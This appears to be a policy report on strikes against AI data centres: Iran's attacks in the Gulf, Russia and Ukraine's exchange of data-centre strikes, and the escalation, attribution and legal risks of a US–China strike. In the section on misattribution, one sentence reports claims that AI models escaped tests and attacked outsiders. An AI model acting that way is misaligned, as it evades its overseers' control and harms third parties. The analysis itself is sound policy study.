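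American policy has moved in the opposite direction from the one Iran wanted. In July, the Trump administration let G42 and American companies in the UAE obtain advanced AI chips without export licences. In October, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country's commitments to the United States remained firm. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, concludes that Iran wanted to make Gulf states hesitate and failed. That may be right about the Gulf states' ambitions, but it is less clear whether the foreign companies whose money and chips they need are hesitating.

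### Spreading out a 5-gigawatt campus

The strikes' greatest effect seems to have been on the UAE's plans for building data centres. The country originally wanted to put all 5 gigawatts of its planned campus on a single site of 26 square kilometres. Four people familiar with the plan told Reuters that officials began to reconsider soon after the first attacks, and that the campus will now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

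They are also considering missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, data centres that handle military or other highly sensitive information might be built underground or inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat, so this would limit the choice of sites.

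Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) overstates Iran's success by presenting the redesign as a victory. The new plan isn't final, the first gigawatt is still being built in Abu Dhabi, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. The newspaper's point about the expense is better supported. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who has criticised American data centres in the Gulf since before the war, told EnterpriseAM that there are many ways to harden a data centre but that they cost a lot. Spending on interceptors and concrete makes computing in the UAE less competitive.

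A dispersed network might not be safe either. If the UAE built ten sites of 500 megawatts, an attacker would have to disable five of them to remove half the capacity. But all ten would probably still be within range of Iranian drones, and the UAE would have more places to defend. AWS had spread its data centres over several zones, and Iran still disabled more than one. Keeping copies of important data outside the Middle East would give better protection, but Gulf laws that require sensitive data to stay in the country make this difficult.

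Iran's strikes reduced cloud capacity in Bahrain and the UAE for many months, but the region's total AI compute is probably still growing. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE alone may well provide more AI compute than the damaged Amazon sites did. There is no good evidence that the strikes changed American or Gulf policy towards Iran. They have changed the price of building in the Gulf and, if the UAE goes ahead with its new plan, will also change the location and design of what it builds.

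That redesign could gradually weaken Iran's threats, because a strike would do less damage to a hardened network than to a single exposed campus. For now, though, the value of what Iran can threaten is growing. Stargate UAE is due to cost about $30 billion for 1 gigawatt. If costs are proportional to capacity, its first 200 megawatts represent roughly $6 billion, and the amount at risk will grow fivefold as the rest opens.

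## Did reciprocal strikes on data centres restrain Ukraine or Russia?

In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres within weeks of one another, so their war is a more direct test of whether retaliation in kind makes an attacker stop than the Gulf is. Russia was already hitting Ukraine's power grid, while Ukraine was hitting Russian oil refineries and the warehouses of online retailers.

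### The exchange of strikes

A Russian attack damaged a Kyiv data centre in July, but Russia's systematic campaign against data centres began in September, according to an internet-exchange representative quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. On 23 September, strikes on Kyiv caused internet problems for about 100,000 households. Russia's defence ministry said two of the data centres hit that day, New-Telco and United DC, served Ukraine's military and security agencies. The newspaper could not verify this, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the sites critical civilian infrastructure. Russia described its strikes as a "mandatory digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

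By the end of the month, Russia had damaged or destroyed about ten data centres in Kyiv, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Ukraine then attacked three sites belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and many of its everyday online services. It also struck a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. In an article for LB.ua, Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, a government body, called the operation a "mirror" response to the Russian attacks.

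| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 September | Russia | Several Kyiv data centres and internet providers | Widespread internet problems; the site housing the hosting company MiroHost's servers destroyed |
| 25–26 September | Russia | Datagroup and Cosmonova, Kyiv | Datagroup damaged; Cosmonova closed for good after a second hit |
| 27 September–6 October | Russia | Vodafone Ukraine, Parkovyi and Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Parkovyi and Omega Telecom shut down |
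| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Site completely halted |
| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Site completely halted |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Extent of damage unclear |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, near St Petersburg | Company reported normal service |
| 19–20 October | Russia | Datagroup and GigaCenter, Kyiv | Datagroup destroyed; GigaCenter damaged |
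| 2 December | Russia | A data centre in Dnipro | Extent of damage unclear |

Ukraine's target on 8 October was not immediately clear. The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant under British sanctions, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* did not establish which of the two was the target. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days left little doubt that Ukraine was targeting Yandex.

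Russia kept up its attacks after the Ukrainian strikes. On the night of 18–19 October, ballistic missiles destroyed the Datagroup site that a drone had damaged in September, according to Mediasat's *Russian ballistic missiles destroy Datagroup’s Kyiv data center* (2026). Datagroup had been repairing the site and now says it can't be restored. The Russian state news agency Sputnik lists strikes on five data centres on six occasions in October in *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026). The true figure is probably higher, because the list omits GigaCenter, whose owner reported damage from an attack on 20 October.

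The latest known strike came on 2 December, when Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. According to the Russian technology site CNews, the defence ministry said Ukraine used it to process intelligence and satellite images. CNews and the pro-government newspaper Argumenty i Fakty both describe earlier strikes in the campaign. Neither mentions a strike on a data centre in November, but neither claims to list every strike.

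Ukraine has not clearly struck another data centre since 18 October. The Russian outlet FederalPress refers to massed attacks on data centres in "October–November", but the business daily Vedomosti lists none after 18 October in its 2 December account.

### Did the energy ceasefire cover data centres?

On 11 October, President Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an "energy ceasefire", effective immediately. He gave no terms, and Moscow did not immediately comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says Russia and Ukraine reach ‘energy ceasefire’ but gives no details* (2026). President Zelenskyy supported the idea but was waiting for details. He offered to stop striking refineries if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system. Trump had announced a similar ceasefire in mid-September, but neither side confirmed it, according to The Tribune's *Trump says Russia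 and Ukraine reach energy ceasefire ‘effective immediately’*.

None of these statements mentions data centres, and Ukraine apparently did not think the ceasefire protected them. According to the Greek news site Dnews, Ukraine paused its attacks on refineries for a few days, then announced on 15 October that it would resume them because Russia had never stopped its own strikes. Ukraine hit the Sberbank site on 14 October, during that pause. The earlier strike on Vladimir came on the day of Trump's announcement, so it is weaker evidence of how Ukraine understood the terms.

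The ceasefire was already breaking down when Ukraine last struck a data centre, so it can't explain why Ukraine stopped these strikes, if Ukraine did stop.

### How much did Russia lose?

The attacks on Yandex disrupted taxi bookings and banking across Russia and in three other former Soviet countries, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says Russia And Ukraine Reach ‘Energy Ceasefire’ But Gives No Details* (2026). An Associated Press report in The New Indian Express adds that some courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Yandex had rehearsed for losing one data centre but not for losing three in four days.

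The facilities hit in October made up about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The newspaper links this figure to an article of 12 October, so it probably covers only the three Yandex sites. It also includes capacity that Ukraine attacked but did not destroy, since part of the Kaluga site survived.

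The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times, while most experts in the Associated Press report expected them to take months, if not years.

Yandex restored its services much faster than anyone could repair the buildings. According to Vedomosti, it opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which the company says normally takes months. Kommersant reports that key cloud services were back by 23 October and that Yandex declared the whole platform normal from 19 November, six weeks after the first strike. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the declaration also restored its contractual service guarantees, so making it while the platform was still unreliable would have been costly.

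On 10 November, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of cloud customers' data and permanently lost the remaining 2.84%, according to the news agency Interfax. Customers who had used its backup service lost nothing. Yandex recovered a larger share of the files in its separate file-storage service because that service kept copies at different sites. On 2 December, the company said it had restored access to 99.99% of those files.

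There is less information about the other two targets. The Associated Press describes the Balakovo site as Sberbank's data centre and AI hub, but the Council on Foreign Relations says it was still under construction. If so, the strike may have delayed the bank's AI plans without affecting its existing services. Sberbank has said little about the damage.

### Why chips matter more than cloud services

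A cloud company with spare machines and copies of its customers' data can move most customers to other servers, as Yandex did. The advanced chips needed to train large AI models are harder for Russia to replace because the leading designs are American and sanctions restrict their sale. Even without sanctions, Russia would face the worldwide shortage of these chips.

Yandex trains models on three supercomputers built with Nvidia A100 chips. Two, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. After the strikes, Mikhail Klimarev of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, thought it unlikely that anything at the sites had survived intact. He wasn't sure the damage could be repaired within a year, "or even at all".

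On 26 October, however, Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and already at new sites, according to Kommersant. No one else has confirmed this, and satellite images show serious damage to the company's data centres. But Klimarev was guessing as an outsider, and equipment can survive in a badly damaged building, as German machine tools did at Schweinfurt. If Yandex is right, the strikes interrupted computing on these machines for some weeks without destroying any of the chips that Russia would struggle to replace.

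Even the complete loss of all three supercomputers would have been small by world standards. Chervonenkis was the world's 19th most powerful supercomputer in November 2021, the rank the Associated Press gives it, but it had fallen to 101st by June 2026, according to CNews. Together, the three machines scored about 50 petaflops in the ranking's standard test. An A100 chip contributes at most about a fiftieth of a petaflop, so they probably contain a few thousand of them. The New Carlisle campus has the equivalent of about 700,000 newer, faster chips.

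The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. Losing a few thousand chips could matter a great deal to Russia, because sanctions limit its ability to replace them.

Damage to other servers can also slow AI work. Valery Stromov, who runs Yandex's virtual assistant, told Forbes that the company uses some servers to answer users during the day and train models at night. If Yandex loses part of this capacity, it will probably serve users first and train less.

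### Data abroad and data at home

Ukraine has kept critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limits what Russia can destroy. The hosting company MiroHost lost the data centre that housed its Ukrainian servers, but the 90–95% of its customers who used infrastructure abroad noticed no disruption. After Russia disabled the Parkovyi data centre, its customers' data was redeployed in the European Union, according to Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026). Cosmonova and Datagroup lost their Kyiv sites and moved their services to backup locations.

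Moving data abroad doesn't protect the equipment that connects people to it. Several television channels went off the air on 26 September, and local internet providers lost network equipment. One of them, Utels, restored service to most customers in about two hours (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations* reports that many providers lack enough backup equipment and routes because of the expense.

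Russia started from a weaker position because its government requires companies to store data inside the country and Yandex had concentrated its services in a few huge sites. There were six according to the Associated Press, and five according to Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that says its drones hit Kaluga (Interfax-Ukraine, *Fire Point*, 2026). Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Russia doesn't have enough air defences for a country its size.

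Both governments promised better protection. Zelenskyy announced on 25 September that Ukraine would strengthen the defence of data centres and communications. A month later, the Russian news site Nakanune reported that Russia's digital and defence ministries were working together on the same problem. Putting data centres underground, as the UAE is considering for its most sensitive data, would help against drones. But construction could take years, and they would still need electricity from power systems that both sides are bombing.

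Yandex is spreading its cloud computing over more sites in different regions, and it now turns on backups automatically for new virtual machines. Its taxi service has prepared for further outages by letting drivers take orders by telephone and receive addresses by text message. These measures should reduce the disruption from another attack, even if they don't make one harder to carry out.

President Putin has also ordered owners of private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running, according to Stan's *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* (2026). This should make it quicker to move essential services after a strike. But customers already occupy nearly 90% of Russia's available cloud resources, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*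 (2026). If data centres as a whole are about as full, the reserve will leave little room for companies that want to expand or train AI models.

Some Russian companies are therefore looking abroad. Ukraine couldn't bomb their data there without attacking a third country, but the host government could cut them off. Moscow would also have to relax its rule on keeping data in Russia. Klimarev predicts that the authorities may relax the rule and ease their restrictions on the internet, so the strikes could leave Russia less isolated and harder to hurt.

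### Did retaliation deter further strikes?

The best evidence for deterrence is the apparent gap in Russian strikes between 20 October and 2 December. Sputnik counted six strikes in October. If strikes came at random at that rate, the chance of a month without any would be about one in 400. Strikes tend to come in bursts, which makes a quiet month more likely, and some may have gone unreported. Still, if there really were none in November, something probably changed.

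Russia may have held back from striking data centres for reasons other than fear of retaliation. By late October, it had already put many of the best-known data centres in Kyiv out of action, and their customers had moved elsewhere. It was also increasing its attacks on Ukraine's power grid and other vital infrastructure as winter approached, and may have preferred to use its missiles on those targets.

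The timing of the strikes is also evidence against deterrence. Russia destroyed Datagroup about a day after the fifth Ukrainian strike and hit GigaCenter a day later, while Yandex was still struggling to restore its services. If Russia had feared losing more data centres, it would have had the most reason to hold back then.

Russia's earlier behaviour is also evidence against deterrence. It began the campaign although its own data centres were more exposed than Ukraine's and Ukrainian drones had already reached refineries deep inside Russia. Moscow may not have expected Ukraine to respond in kind, or it may have thought the military benefit worth the risk. Oleg Ivannikov, a Russian military adviser quoted in Argumenty i Fakty, says the aim is to cut Ukraine's armed forces off from the internet entirely. If the government shares this aim, it won't stop just because Ukraine causes Russians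 inconveniences such as longer waits for taxis.

It is equally hard to show that Russia deterred Ukraine. Ukraine's last known strike on a data centre came three days after it announced that it would resume bombing refineries, so it may have wanted its drones for that instead. Russia's remaining data centres may also have been better defended by then.

### Did the strikes provoke more strikes?

Russia's campaign almost certainly influenced Ukraine's choice of targets. Ukraine first struck a Yandex site about two weeks after Russia's heavy attacks on Kyiv's data centres, and a Ukrainian government body publicly called the operation a response. Ukraine may have had other reasons, since disrupting Yandex interfered with payments and deliveries across Russia. But without the Russian strikes, it might have kept to refineries and warehouses.

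There is much less reason to think that Ukraine's retaliation provoked Russia. Russia had already attacked the Datagroup site in September, before Ukraine had hit any data centre, and had struck Cosmonova and Parkovyi more than once. Its later attack on Datagroup looks like revenge because it came so soon after the strike on VKontakte and used ballistic missiles instead of a drone. But Russia had another reason to use ballistic missiles, because the war with Iran had used up many of the American Patriot interceptors that Ukraine needs to shoot them down.

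### Or did both sides follow a wider war?

Russia and Ukraine were already trying to exhaust each other with long-range attacks, and data centres were one target among many. On the night Russia hit Dnipro, its drones also struck logistics centres in Odesa and Pryluky. In late November, Ukraine was still attacking energy and industrial sites in Russia, and the Russian defence ministry claimed to have shot down 318 drones in one night, according to the Greek site Enikos. Both sides apparently paused their strikes on data centres while continuing other long-range attacks.

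This reading explains why both sides were willing to attack data centres and why neither treated the attacks as the start of something new. It doesn't explain why Ukraine began attacking them in October, after years of war. The most plausible account combines the two readings, with Russia's campaign prompting Ukraine to add data centres to its targets in an air war that would have continued anyway. After that, neither side seems to have chosen its targets with much regard for the safety of its own data centres.

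A full record of the strikes, especially the share of each side's attacks that hit data centres, would help to test this account. If retaliation deterred Russia, Russia's share should have fallen after Ukraine's strikes, while Russia still had suitable data centres to attack and kept attacking other targets. If retaliation provoked Russia, the share should have risen, and Russia should have attacked sites it had previously left alone. If only the wider war shaped the choice of targets, each side's share should have depended on weapons supplies, the season and the remaining targets, regardless of what the other side had just hit.

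Internal documents would be even better evidence. A Russian order to spare data centres for fear of losing more of Russia's own would be strong evidence of deterrence. A target list drawn up before 8 October that already included a second strike on Datagroup would weaken the case for provocation.

Public offers of mutual restraint would also be useful evidence. Zelenskyy offered to stop attacking Russian refineries if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's energy system, so Moscow knew how it could protect its refineries. Neither government is known to have made a similar offer about data centres.

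## Could a strike between the United States and China stay limited?

Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they bombed each other's data centres, so neither had to worry about starting one. The United States and China are at peace, and both have nuclear weapons.

### What the CNAS report recommends

In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), brought the idea of such a strike into the news. Its author, Jacob Stokes, advised then-Vice President Joe Biden on national security. Stokes examines how AGI would change the rivalry between the two countries if it were imminent or already existed, but he doesn't predict that it will arrive.

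One of CNAS's nine recommendations is that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, track the inputs to AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes therefore recommends rehearsing an intervention, not carrying one out, a distinction that some of the coverage lost. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports Stokes as saying that the United States "should" try to sabotage Chinese AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presents the same passage as describing what a state that had fallen behind *could* do.

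Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, this is because states already accept them to some extent as normal conduct short of war. The report's final option is missiles and bombs, which it calls the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation. Bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries have not crossed. This ranking is plausible as a rule, but a cyberattack that wrecked a power grid could easily provoke a stronger response than a missile that hit a half-built data hall.

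The report's caveats weaken the case for any attack. CNAS argues that the first state to build AGI wouldn't automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. AGI might also emerge gradually, with no moment that outsiders could observe. And AGI is the guiding goal in Silicon Valley but not, so far, in China's AI community. A president who accepted all this would struggle to say which data centre to hit and when, or what the attack would gain.

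Stokes has acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), published by the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, calls the idea extremely reckless. Dir.bg criticises the report for not considering China's probable response.

### How China responded

The angriest replies came from the Chinese press. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an opinion piece in the state-run Global Times, calls talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism". It treats the CNAS report as close to official thinking, partly because CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. The article does not threaten a specific response.

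Hu Xijin, a former editor of the newspaper, was much more specific. In a post on the social network Weibo, he argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, Hu suggested putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile, at a cost of a few hundred million yuan. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible. Hu says he wants to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. He was giving a personal view, so his post is weak evidence of what the government would do.

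The Chinese government itself doesn't appear to have commented on the report, and its Foreign Ministry's statements on other AI disputes at the time don't show how it would respond to a missile strike. On 9 September, spokeswoman Mao Ning called for more cooperation on AI after American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, as reported in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). Five days later, her colleague Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

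### Retaliation that outgrows the first strike

China could answer the loss of a data centre by destroying an American one. Suppose the first strike does one unit of damage, and each reply does r times as much damage as the attack before it. If r is below 1, the exchange dies away, and

total damage = 1/(1 − r).

The total is 2 units if r is 0.5 and 10 units if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the exchange goes on until one side deliberately stops.

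Two governments can escalate even if both intend restraint. If each means to reply with 80% of the damage it suffered, but overestimates that damage by 30%, each reply will do 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, times as much damage as the last. Such overestimates are likely, because the attacker may count only chips while the victim also counts deaths, lost services and humiliation.

It is also unclear what would count as an equal reply. China makes so few AI chips that losing 100,000 of them would hurt it far more than the same loss would hurt the United States. Beijing may therefore decide that destroying an equal number of American chips is not enough and look for targets outside the AI industry, as Hu did.

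The attacker can end the exchange by not responding to one retaliatory strike. The United States did this in June 2025, when it left Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid unanswered. Spare computing capacity would also help, because a government that has already used it to restore services at banks and hospitals is under less pressure to retaliate immediately.

The nearest precedent between the two countries is from 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed faulty maps, apologised and paid compensation. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts but didn't use force. Many Chinese never believed the explanation, but it gave their government a way to avoid a confrontation. China was much weaker then, and an American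 president who had announced a strike on a Chinese data centre could not plausibly call it an accident.

### An attack blamed on the wrong state

Missiles leave wreckage and radar tracks, so the victim will usually find out who fired them. Sabotage is harder to trace. The victim may not even be sure it happened, because training runs also fail and data centres also catch fire by accident.

Suppose American investigators find evidence that is four times as likely after Chinese sabotage as after an accident. In a quiet year, the government might have put the chance of sabotage at 10% beforehand, and the evidence should raise that to 31%. In a crisis, it might have started at 50%, and the same evidence should raise that to 80%. Leaders are therefore most likely to blame a rival wrongly when relations are already bad.

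Either government might also wrongly blame the other for an attack. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Russia may threaten data centres in northern Europe, particularly with attacks below the level of open war. If Russia damaged an American company's site there during a dispute over Taiwan, Washington might suspect Beijing. TechRadar reports that American companies' AI models have escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. If one broke into a Chinese data centre, Beijing might doubt that it had acted without orders from Washington.

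Time is the best protection against this kind of mistake. A developer with recent backups can resume work while investigators examine the equipment, so its government needn't choose a response within hours. The accused state could help by handing over network records, though it would be reluctant to reveal how its spies work. Leaders could also decide before any crisis how much evidence they would require for a military response, and commit to requiring stronger evidence for missile strikes than for sanctions.

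### A strike that looks like an attack on nuclear forces

China has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. CNAS (2025) warned that if the United States struck DF-26 launchers, conventional DF-21 sites or their command centres, Beijing might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack and use nuclear weapons. Even if the United States wanted only to destroy a data centre, it would have a reason to hit these missiles first, since China could fire them at American bases in response.

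Shared infrastructure creates a similar danger. A data centre might handle military communications, or draw power from the same substation as a command post. The attacker may not know this, because cloud companies rarely reveal which customers use which building. If a strike cut Chinese officers off from some of their forces, they could suspect a much larger attack.

Hu's proposal would put American officers in the same position. They could track an intercontinental missile headed for the United States on radar, but they couldn't tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

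Each government could reduce this risk by keeping nuclear command systems out of commercial data centres and off the power lines that feed them. It would also have to convince the other side that it had done so, preferably without revealing where the systems are. An attacker could leave missile bases, air defences and the power grid alone, but its aircraft and bases would then be more exposed to retaliation. The measures that best protect an attacker's forces are also the most likely to frighten a nuclear power.

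### Data centres in other countries

A government that wants to retaliate without hitting its rival's homeland may choose a data centre in another country. *Clouds of war*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a data centre can serve a state from outside its borders. Attacking an American company's data centre in Asia might seem more cautious, and more likely to leave room for negotiation, than attacking one in Virginia, which would be an attack on the United States itself.

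Striking a rival's data centre in a third country may be more cautious than striking the rival's own territory, but it can draw that country into the conflict. If China hit an American-owned data centre in Japan or Australia, it would be attacking a treaty ally of the United States. The United States would have to respond or cast doubt on its promises to every other ally. A host without such a treaty could also widen the conflict, for example by opening its bases to one side or closing its ports to the other.

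Governments could block this route by keeping their most strategically important training runs at home. Washington could also say in advance whether its treaties cover a privately owned data centre. Host governments could require foreign armed forces to use separate buildings, which would make ordinary cloud sites less tempting targets. Iran's attacks on Amazon sites suggest that separation would not be enough by itself, because Iran justified them by citing military work that nobody has publicly linked to the damaged sites.

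### Fear of the next strike

After one missile strike, China would have to decide whether it was the only one. Suppose a second wave would cost it 100, and that by attacking American launch bases first it could prevent half of this loss. Widening the war would cost it another 20. If p is the chance of a second wave, attacking first is worthwhile when

50p > 20,

or when p is above 40%. The United States might have no plans for another strike and still face an attack, because China only has to *expect* one.

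A promise to stop would not be very convincing by itself, since a government planning a second wave would make the same promise. Moving bombers and ships out of range would be more convincing, because China could see them leave and would have some warning if they returned. China could also reduce its own fear by spreading out its data centres. If it stood to lose only 50 in a second wave, the threshold would rise from 40% to 80%. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI industry resilient for a similar reason, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

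Several small dangers can together make a limited strike very risky. If uncontrolled retaliation, wrong attribution, nuclear confusion, attacks on other countries and fear of another strike each had an independent 10% chance of causing a wider war, the total risk would be 41%. Removing one of these dangers would reduce the total only to 34%. In practice, the same bad crisis would make all of them more likely, so they would tend to occur together. The total would then be somewhat lower than 41% if each danger still had an overall chance of 10%.

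### What experiments and wargames show

Stokes ranks cyberattacks below bombs on the assumption that people respond to the weapon as well as to the damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in survey experiments on the American public, published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2019. They described hypothetical attacks that used different weapons but did similar damage. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack.

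One possible reason is that people treat a physical attack as a sign of what will come next. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that a physical attack on a pipeline or water plant could historically signal the start or escalation of a wider conflict. Malware in the same plant isn't necessarily such a signal. Sabotage may therefore provoke less retaliation than missiles that destroy the same number of chips. But the experiments tested Americans, so they don't show how Chinese citizens or leaders would react. Respondents also weren't judging an attack on a programme their government considered essential to national survival.

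Wargames can test groups making decisions under pressure. In a 2023 article in *International Organization*, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on a crisis game with 580 players. They varied whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that were confident in their own cyber weapons therefore planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and this was a greater danger than fear of being hacked. That fear didn't create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams were more inclined to automate their nuclear forces or let subordinates decide when to use them, which raises the risk of accidental use.

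For AI, this suggests a risk from an attacker who thinks sabotage will work perfectly. A state that believed it had hidden malware throughout China's command network might see little danger in bombing a data centre. If the malware then failed, the state would face retaliation it had assumed it could prevent.

Exercises about AGI itself are newer and less controlled. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first recommended more aggressive action, which the government could not have carried out in time without bypassing its usual procedures. This fits the view that beliefs about AI could cause a war even if they are wrong. But the participants came with their own beliefs, so those who already favoured force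 may have been more likely to see AGI as decisive. MIRI's tabletop exercises, in which teams often sabotaged each other's AI, have a similar weakness because they had no comparison group.

None of these studies compares a missile strike on an AI data centre with a cyberattack that does the same damage. An experiment could randomly assign participants to one scenario or the other, and could also vary whether the target country expects to recover in one month or twelve.

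Choices in surveys and wargames are an uncertain guide to what leaders would do. In a 2022 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental effects, one from political elites and one from the general public, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. If voters are more willing to retaliate for a bombing than for a cyberattack, leaders probably are too. But this doesn't tell us how many leaders would retaliate. If 30% of survey respondents favour a military response, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that a president would order one. A president has secret intelligence, hears objections from generals and allies, and knows that real people will die. Wargame players also know that the game will end that day and that they won't have to live with the consequences.

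### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The UN Charter allows a state to use force without Security Council authorisation only in self-defence against an armed attack, which many governments take to include an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a peacetime strike to stop China from reaching AGI in a year or two would almost certainly be illegal. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had a similar preventive purpose.

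Once two states are fighting, the law of armed conflict determines what they may hit. Article 52 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a two-part test for buildings and other objects:

- The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
- Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a *definite* military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

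China has joined this protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts much the same test and interprets it more broadly to include some economic activity that sustains a war.

A data centre with both civilian and military customers can be a lawful target. But an attack on it is illegal if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as striking at night or warning the staff if circumstances permit.

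| Work at the data centre during a war | Is it a military target? |
|---|---|
| Banking and hospital records only | No |
| Banking, plus target selection for forces in combat | Yes, but expected civilian harm may still rule out an attack |
| Training a model that the army has ordered | Probably, since "purpose" includes intended future use |
| Training a general model that the army might adopt one day | Doubtful, because the military advantage is speculative |

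An attacker could justify less civilian harm if the rival could move its work to other chips within a week, because the strike would bring only a small military advantage. Even a long delay might bring little military advantage if the model had no clear military use.

Civilian harm is also difficult to estimate. An attacker should count patients who are likely to die because a hospital loses its records, but not ordinary inconvenience. Lawyers disagree about whether deleting civilian data legally counts as damaging a civilian object. This matters for cyberattacks, which might erase years of a company's work without breaking any equipment.

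An attacker that followed these rules could still start a war, but it could use them to show more clearly that its attack was limited. If it published evidence that one building was being used to select targets for the enemy's missiles, the enemy would have some reason to think that ordinary data centres were safe.

### Declared responses and hotlines

A government could reduce the risk of miscalculation by declaring how it would respond to an attack on its AI industry. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The experts and leaders considered a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI the most important. Several contributors work for companies that sell AI security, though deterrence strategy is mainly the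 job of governments.

A declared response works best if it has an upper limit. For example, Washington might announce that it would answer the destruction of a data centre with an attack of similar size and would not strike China's nuclear command. China would then know that a limited attack need not lead to nuclear war, but it might also decide that such an attack was worth the retaliation. Governments often keep their threats vague for this reason, but vague threats make it harder for a rival to recognise a reply as limited.

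A hotline could help after a strike. The attacker could tell its rival how many missiles were coming, where they would land and that no more would follow. A country accused of sabotage could use the line to deny it. The main difficulty is getting the other side to answer. After a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

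Regular talks might make officials more willing to pick up the phone. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Diplomats could use it to agree on what each side would report, and how soon, if an AI system caused serious damage abroad. But AI policy talks held twice a year can't replace direct contact with a military officer who can verify a missile launch within minutes.

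### Remote sites and verified limits

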